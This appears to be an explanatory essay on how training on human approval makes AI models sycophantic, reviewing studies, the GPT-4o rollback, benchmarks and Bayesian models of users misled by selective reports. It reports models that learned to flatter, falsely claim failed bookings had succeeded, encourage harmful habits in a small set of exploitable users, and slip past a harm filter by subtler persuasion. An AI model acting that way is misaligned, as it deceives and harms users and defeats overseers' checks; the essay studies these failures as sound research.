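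The raters chose the balanced reply in 38% of comparisons, but the trained model gives one only 17% of the time. This is because training raises the probability of whatever scores best, and doesn't try to reproduce the raters' split. How far it goes depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 83% |
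| 0.1 | 148 | 99% |

The same process can reduce agreement. If raters had chosen the balanced reply 62% of the time, training with $\beta$ at 0.25 would have cut agreement from 40% to 8%.

### When does agreement rise?

In practice, rewards vary within each group. Some agreeing replies are clumsy and some balanced ones are excellent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that allows for this. They consider users who state or imply a false belief, and compare replies that agree with it to replies that don't. Training makes agreement more common if and only if

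$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{does not agree}\right]$$

where each side is an average over the starting model's replies. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so they would write 4 for 0.25.) The underlying theorem holds for any behaviour that someone can score, so we could apply it to leaving out unfavourable facts.

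The exponential gives the highest-scoring replies extra weight, so stronger training can reverse the effect of light training. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten balanced replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and light training with $\beta$ at 2 raises agreement from 40% to 45%. Stronger training, with $\beta$ at 0.25, reduces agreement to below 1% because the few excellent balanced replies get most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues show this reversal with a similar example, and also show that when training is light enough, the average scores determine whether agreement rises or falls.

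The starting model also matters, because training of a given strength has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a false belief. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the later stages of training change how firmly a model holds its answer far more than how much a user's claim sways it. So a model that yields to users more often after training may have become less sure of its answers rather than more deferential.

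The reward comes to score agreement higher through comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. Agreement winning most of these comparisons isn't always enough, because a few that it loses by a wide margin can outweigh many that it wins narrowly. Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button in a chat app is judging a reply to their own prompt, whereas a paid rater is usually judging replies to a stranger's.

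They also measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others.

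So these reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts. But raters could look up the answers to those questions. Whether a café will survive is harder to check, so reward models might do worse on questions like the woman's. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no company has.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the worked example it is 0.5, which cancels the agreeing reply's lead and leaves agreement at 40%. Any flattery that the model learned from human text therefore remains. Such a small correction changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, so the model keeps most of the other things it learned from the raters.

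To apply the penalty, developers need a program that detects agreement with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement is hard to detect when a reply endorses a view through selective framing, as the café reply does. A model may also learn to write replies that the detector misses. The researchers have not yet tested how much a minimal penalty improves on cruder ones.

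*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) instead proposes penalizing emotional mirroring. A second program measures how similar the reply's emotional tone is to that of the user's message, with 1 meaning identical. The model loses reward in proportion to any similarity above 0.3. This might discourage an assistant from matching the woman's excitement, but it could still list the same one-sided facts in a flat tone without penalty.

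### Removing or hiding the incentive

Other proposals try to stop a system from gaining reward by changing people. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing those preferences would earn nothing. In the café example, developers could score a reply by how the woman would have rated it with her original beliefs. But she was hoping for good news from the start, so she might have liked the flattering reply even then. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in a therapy chatbot. If its user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that optimises for his initial preferences may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

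*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train a system without exposing it to the incentive, which still exists in the world. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as might be true of a person's political beliefs. During training, developers score each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

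In one illustration, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is in the way, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary system pushes the person. A system trained with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person were still there, so it gets no credit for clearing the path.

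If we treated the woman's confidence as delicate, a reply would get no reward for raising it. But praise could still get a high rating because she enjoys it, and it could make her overconfident. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that their method is safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad, which is hard to prove. In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method also requires developers to estimate what would have happened under the default action, and beliefs are hard to observe. Even if the method worked perfectly, a balanced reply would get no credit for correcting the woman's beliefs.

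Developers can instead penalise a system directly for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how users' preferences would change under different recommenders. They penalised a recommender for choosing items that users would have valued less with their initial preferences, or with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

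Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender with a long horizon and no penalty scored 7.49 for engagement, but only −0.08 when the researchers valued the same items by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the second score rose to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, which a company might be reluctant to accept. The researchers deliberately chose a simulation that rewarded manipulation, and real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

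Such a penalty also discourages good influence. If we penalised an assistant for every departure from the woman's original 50%, a balanced reply that moved her to a more accurate 35% would lose reward too. The 2024 paper compares eight possible targets for systems that can change people's preferences, and each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious target allows an action only if every version of the person, before or after any change, would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action by the recommender meets this condition.

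### Isn't the target a choice?

Someone might object that the company did choose these effects, because it decided to train on ratings, which depend on what replies do to people, and so also chose whatever wins approval. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommenders, writing that whoever picks one is "implicitly also choosing to induce specific internal states in users".

A designer can choose a measure without choosing every way of raising it. For example, a school that pays teachers for good exam results has not chosen for them to leak the questions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that incentives come from the goal and the environment together, and designers usually control only part of the environment.

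In the worked example, the company chose to train on ratings and set $\beta$ at 0.25, but it did not choose how often raters preferred the agreeing reply (62% of the time) or how often the starting model agreed (40%). If raters had preferred the other reply 62% of the time, the same two decisions would have produced an assistant that agreed 8% of the time rather than 83%.

This argument depends on the company not knowing what raters prefer. The company can find out before training by comparing the rewards for agreeing and balanced replies, as Shapira and colleagues did. If it learns that the reward favours flattery and trains on it anyway, it still may not want anyone to be overconfident, but it can no longer say that it didn't foresee the result.

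## Has training on approval produced such behaviour?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training on approval can produce such behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on the approval of simulated users.

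In each round of training, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They adjusted the model to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used 128,000 different opening prompts in four settings:

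- Therapy talk: users described a harmful habit or urge, such as gambling, and wanted support for giving in to it. The model learned to encourage them and to leave out the consequences.
- Bookings: users asked for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed, and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all.
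- Risky acts: users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more of the simulated users went ahead.
- Politics: users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in most of the settings.

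The settings differ in how the model earned its approval. In the political conversations, it could get a good rating just by pleasing the user. In the booking conversations, a false claim of success earned a good rating because users believed they had a ticket. In the conversations about risky acts, the rating depended on what users did, because those who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards. Training favoured the booking and risky-act replies because of how they influenced people, which brings them close to manipulation as Pepp and colleagues define it.

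However, the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky acts to reliably lead to better ratings. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but it doesn't measure how often real people give it.

### Singling out 2% of users

Most people who want to stop gambling wouldn't reward a counsellor for encouraging them to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Some gave gameable feedback, which is approval that a system can win by harmful means, while the others rated only appropriate advice highly.

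Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while advising everyone else appropriately. This earned more reward than treating everyone alike, which would have lost the approval of one group or the other.

The model could tell the two groups apart from notes at the start of each conversation, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Williams and colleagues worried that this made the task too easy, so they ran another version with equal numbers of each kind, distinguished only by whether their favourite colour was red or blue. Only the users who liked red gave gameable feedback. The model learned to give them harmful advice, and learned this faster than it had with the original notes.

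The colour version is the study's best evidence about the effect of the training target alone. Nothing in ordinary text suggests that people who like red should get worse advice about gambling, so the model must have learned that from the ratings. It might, however, have learned from human writing that gullible people are easy to mislead.

In another version, both kinds of users began with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. So users who would never have rewarded harmful advice sometimes received it because other users had rewarded it.

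### Two remedies and a blind spot

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, so that a thumbs up for bad advice wouldn't count. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The model being trained stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at catching this, perhaps because such doubts can be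 reasonable.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

The researchers also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the trained models. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. Another checks whether the model rates a poem or an argument more favorably when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Training on gameable feedback often made no difference to the scores, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety training improved some scores without making the model safer in the therapy setting.

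These tests probably missed the problem because they never gave the model a reason to treat the tester as one of the 2%. A company could look for it by checking conversations like those it trained on, but outside testers usually don't have them.

### Did the model mean to do it?

Williams and colleagues asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by claiming that the advice was good for the user, sometimes after misreading the user's notes. It quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without claiming that it would help the user.

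A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer, so this may not be evidence of intent. The researchers also used an extreme prompt that pressed the model to keep explaining its motives. They call what they saw "motivated reasoning" and don't draw a firm conclusion about intent. The behaviour could reflect either a goal of winning approval or a habit accompanied by a justification.

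The experiment also provides little evidence about slow influence, such as making someone dependent over many conversations. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and the model behaved no worse than with one or two steps.

The main results weren't limited to Llama. Three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, though all of these are small by current standards. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which preference training led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

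### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

In the update, OpenAI added the reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and trained it on more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

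Before the release, the update had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when metrics looked good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let volunteers try some models early.

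This case is better evidence than a simulation that training on approval can go wrong in a commercial product, because real people gave the ratings. But it is harder to isolate the effect of training on approval here than in a simulation. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not report how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes together, so we can't tell from the recovery which of them caused the problem.

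Approval was one of the rewards in training, and it also helped OpenAI decide whether to release the result. A company that never trained on ratings could still end up with a flattering assistant if it built several versions and kept releasing the one that users liked best.

### Competing for an audience

Companies also want approval from customers, voters and followers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. One method trained the model only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

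El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check the models' messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
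| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, the exception being Llama's rate of disinformation on social media. El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, the largest of which is a 189% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media. In absolute terms, that is about three more posts in every hundred.

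Some of the errors were small. In one post, the trained model changed a death toll from 78 to 80. In one sales pitch, it described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. The silicone claim might appeal to a shopper, but it is less clear why anyone would prefer the wrong death toll.

With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches beat the original model's only 50.08% of the time, but its rate of misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences. Fine-tuning may have made the model slightly less accurate for reasons unrelated to approval. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two explanations.

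El and Zou also tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The gain in appeal therefore extended beyond simulated customers, but the test doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because of their false claims.

### Training for warmth

People may like an assistant for its warmth, which seems harmless in itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth has harmful side effects. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the results.

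The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user's message included a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France, and 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

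Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have had this effect. They rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on those. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on a knowledge test, so most of them hadn't simply become less capable.

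An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) points out that the problem arose without any feedback or preference training, so nobody rewarded these models for approval. Training on warm replies may have made them more likely to agree with users, because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other.

The result still matters for training on approval. Suppose raters never prefer a false answer to a true one, but prefer a warm reply to a cold one. Training on their choices would make the assistant warmer, and it might then agree with more false beliefs, although no rater wanted that. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this, so it is an inference.

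### Has sycophancy fallen?

The answer depends on the test. Some current models almost never fail the older, simpler tests. In a small trial of one such set of tests in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four models gave no sycophantic replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. But Williams and colleagues' models could also pass simple tests while giving harmful advice to particular users.

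Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested whether models would reverse their answers to everyday questions, such as whether a habit is good or bad. They asked each model every question 30 times and kept the questions it answered consistently. Then they asked those questions again, adding only that the user preferred the opposite view. Across 17 models, the share of answers that flipped ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B, a much older and smaller model. Some flips may be reasonable, since a user's preferences are relevant to whether a hobby would be good for them. Models flipped most on topics such as education and relationships, and least on the environment and health.

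Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of replies, flipped less often. So on this test, the models that won more approval were less sycophantic. They were probably also more capable in other ways, and voters may have rewarded that.

Newer models aren't always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which was not significantly different from the Gemini 2.0 score.

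Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran the test closest to the café reply. They sent messages about 30 decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. They sent each message twice, with the user leaning a different way each time, and counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in the replies. A model that ignored the leaning would have given equal numbers for and against it across the two versions, but all 102 gave more in favour. The imbalance was somewhat smaller in the earliest models and has shown no significant trend since 2024.

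Conlon and Schwardmann also found a limit to how much flattery people reward. In their experiment with 1,500 participants, people rated a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The differences were small, at most 0.07 points on a five-point scale, but the ratings should have risen if more agreement always won more approval. Companies may already have settled near the level of sycophancy that users like best, which would explain why it has stopped rising but would also give companies little reason to reduce it.

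Longer conversations are harder for current models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user send each model five messages, often repeating a request or pushing back. Eight widely used models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure. 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult and favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed, so these rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

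None of these tests can measure how much of the sycophancy came from training on approval, because they were run on finished models, and models also learn from human writing and from examples of good replies. But Pulipaka and colleagues did show that much of the sycophancy is easy to remove. When they instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. The replies also became colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings and circumstances, or overrode their choices, 42% of the time, up from 5%. An instruction to be both accurate and warm reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models they tried, without making them colder, though the researchers had tuned the instruction to do well on their own test.

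## Why can an agreeable assistant mislead even a careful reasoner?

Flattery could leave the woman with the café badly mistaken even if she is neither vain nor gullible, because the value of a piece of evidence depends on how it reached her.

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical rule for changing a belief when new evidence arrives. She takes the odds that her plan is sound and multiplies them by a ratio, which measures how much more likely she would be to receive this report if the plan were sound than if it weren't:

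$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{not sound})}$$

She starts out 50% confident that the plan is sound, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose the assistant gives her five separate favourable reports, and she treats each as twice as likely if the plan is sound as if it isn't. Her odds double five times, to 32 to 1, and she ends up 97% confident.

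She has followed the rule correctly but put the wrong numbers into it. If the assistant chose the reports because they favour her view, and could have found five like them for almost any café, she would have received good news whether or not her plan was sound. Each ratio is then 1, and she should still be at 50%, even if all the reports are true.

Many assistants fall between being impartial and always giving good news. Suppose an impartial assistant's report would be favourable two times in three if a user's plan is sound and one time in three if it isn't. Her assistant is impartial half the time and otherwise always picks good news. A favourable report then has a chance of 5/6 if the plan is sound and 2/3 if it isn't. The ratio is only 1.25, so five such reports should raise her confidence in the plan from 50% to about 75%. To work this out, she would need to know how often the assistant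 picks good news regardless of whether the plan is sound, and she can't learn that from five favourable reports alone.

### A model of delusional spiralling

In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could in principle make even a perfect Bayesian reasoner confident of something false.

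In their model, a user talks to a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two relevant facts. Each fact points towards the true answer with a probability of 60% and away from it with a probability of 40%.
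3. The chatbot reports one fact.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot replies either impartially, reporting one of the two facts at random, or sycophantically, reporting whatever claim, true or false, would most increase the user's belief in the opinion she just stated. Suppose she says she has doubts about the flu shot, and the two facts are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that one child had a severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic chatbot would tell her about the allergic reaction or claim that the study did find a link. The *sycophancy rate*, written $\pi$, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic.

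The user starts out 50% confident in the false answer and unaware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues call growth in that confidence over the conversation a delusional spiral, and a catastrophic one if it reaches 99% within 100 rounds. She treats each report as 1.5 times as likely if the answer it supports is true as if it is false, so she reaches 99% once she has received twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones.

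Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common at a rate of 0.1, and they happened in half of all conversations at a rate of 1. A chatbot with a rate of 1 ignores the facts entirely, so the user becomes certain of either answer depending on which opinion she happened to voice early on.

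Because false claims alone could have caused some of this, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate above zero. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas agreeable ones accumulate because a misleading report makes the user more likely to voice the false view, which the chatbot then supports again.

### Would truthfulness or a warning protect her?

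Chandra and colleagues first tested a remedy that limited the chatbot to true statements, though it could still choose which of its two facts to report. The restriction reduced spiralling but did not eliminate it, and the increase was again significant at a sycophancy rate of 0.1.

The model is simple enough that we can calculate approximate rates of catastrophic spiralling directly from its settings. For a user who doesn't suspect sycophancy, they are:

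| Sycophancy rate | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Truthfulness helps a lot, but a chatbot that never says anything false can still leave about one user in seven almost certain of a falsehood.

The second remedy was to warn the user. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates that estimate along with her view of vaccines as the conversation goes on. The warning reduced spiralling at every sycophancy rate. Spiralling remained significantly above the level for an impartial chatbot at rates between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from 0.6 upwards, because the user quickly notices when a chatbot nearly always agrees with her and stops relying on it.

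When a user with an accurate picture of her sources is 99% sure of an answer, she is right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. If she starts at 50%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99. For the warned user, this limit applies to the average over all the rates she considers possible, so some chatbots could mislead her more often. But the average is still far below the 31% in the table. The large effects in the model come from a user who reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

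When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies by pairing a truthful chatbot with a warned user, spiralling was again lower than for an unwarned user. But it increased with the sycophancy rate, and at rates of 0.2 and above it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Surprisingly, the truthful chatbot misled the warned user more often than one that could invent facts. The researchers suspect that selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

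A person who knows someone's strategy can still be influenced by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without an investigation, he convicts nobody, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor then designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and his beliefs stay accurate throughout, but he now convicts 60 people because each person implicated is 50% likely to be guilty.

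The remaining risk to each user is small, but chatbots have a great many users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion people is still a million.

### Warnings given to real people

People who read a real warning learn much less than the simulated user knows. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner identifying the chatbot only as AI. A third group was also warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth was further warned that this can harm relationships and well-being.

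The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But no label reliably made people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. The warnings may still have had a small effect on how right people felt, since the results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

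Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the labels didn't change. On the Bayesian account, labels may also fail because a person can't correct for a slanted answer without knowing how slanted it is. A warning that the chatbot "may agree" gives her a reason to doubt her conclusion but doesn't help her reach a better one.

Training can teach people specific precautions against sycophancy. In a small experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final version. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. About half then learned precautions such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism, while the rest learned general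 prompting skills.

People whose first rankings were worse received worse advice, partly because the model repeated their mistakes. The special training made the model much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, but no less likely to include it somewhere in the list. It also did not detectably improve people's final rankings. Someone who sees her own mistake in the model's advice may take it for a second opinion and count her first opinion twice. The researchers note that the model may repeat mistakes without trying to please the user, since language models tend to reuse whatever is already in the conversation.

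### Growing confidence without getting closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result about examples. Suppose a user who has seen some initial data $d_0$ is trying to work out how some part of the world behaves. She picks a hypothesis $h^*$ at random according to her current beliefs and tells it to the assistant. An unbiased assistant would ignore $h^*$ and give her examples drawn from the world as it is. With enough examples, she would settle on the hypothesis that fits the world best.

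A sycophantic assistant instead gives her examples of what she would see if $h^*$ were true. If she takes the next example, $d_1$, for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, then for every hypothesis $h$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The left side is her new belief in $h$, averaged over the hypotheses she might have voiced and the examples she might have received. It equals her old belief, so on average the conversation brings her no closer to the truth.

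To check this with the café, imagine many women who each give their café a 50% chance of lasting. Half tell the assistant that their café will last, and half that it won't. The assistant gives the first group favourable reports two-thirds of the time and the second group one-third of the time. After the first report, the half of the women who heard good news rise to 67% and the half who heard bad news fall to 33%, so the average is still 50%. As the reports continue, about half of the women become almost certain that their cafés will last and the other half almost certain that they won't, whatever the cafés' real prospects.

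None of this requires confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out or favour evidence for what one already believes. The women weigh every report as they should, given that they believe it describes the real world.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. People who guessed "even numbers increasing by two" tended to propose triples like 8-10-12, which fit their guess. These triples also fit the actual rule, which was "increasing numbers", so people grew confident in a guess that was too narrow.

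In the new version, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the triples, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. The experiment had 557 participants and three rounds. In each round, people saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right from 0 to 100. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and what came next depended on the group:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
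|---|---|---|
| Gave triples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about which triples to give | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Gave triples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Gave random triples of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

A fifth group's chatbot praised people's thinking without any instructions about triples, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

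The result for the ordinary chatbot matters most because nobody had told it to confirm anything. Its users found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random triples, and they became more confident while the others became much less so. Random triples helped because they often contradicted a narrow guess. Someone who thinks the numbers increase by two learns nothing from 8-10-12 but has to reconsider after seeing a descending triple.

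The evidence for the finer comparisons is weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule more often when the chatbot's examples contradicted their guesses than when they confirmed them, but the difference, 14.1% against 8.4%, was not statistically significant. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating. The researchers suggest that the ordinary chatbot may not have been trying to please users, and may instead have taken a stated guess as a request for matching examples or continued the pattern in the conversation. Whatever the cause, every triple shown to the group that saw only confirming ones was a valid example of the rule.

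### What this means for definitions and blame

A rule against false statements wouldn't have helped that group. It also wouldn't rule out the truthful chatbot in the simulations, whose only fault is how it selects what to report.

These results also bear on how to define manipulation. Noggle holds that manipulators induce mistakes, which fits the unwarned user, who wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial. But the warned user makes no such mistake. She handles the evidence correctly, yet she still occasionally becomes sure of a falsehood, and more often than she would with an impartial source. Only the way the chatbot chose its replies can explain what is wrong in her case. Klenk's indifference view can account for this, because on that view, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer chose its method in order to reveal reasons.

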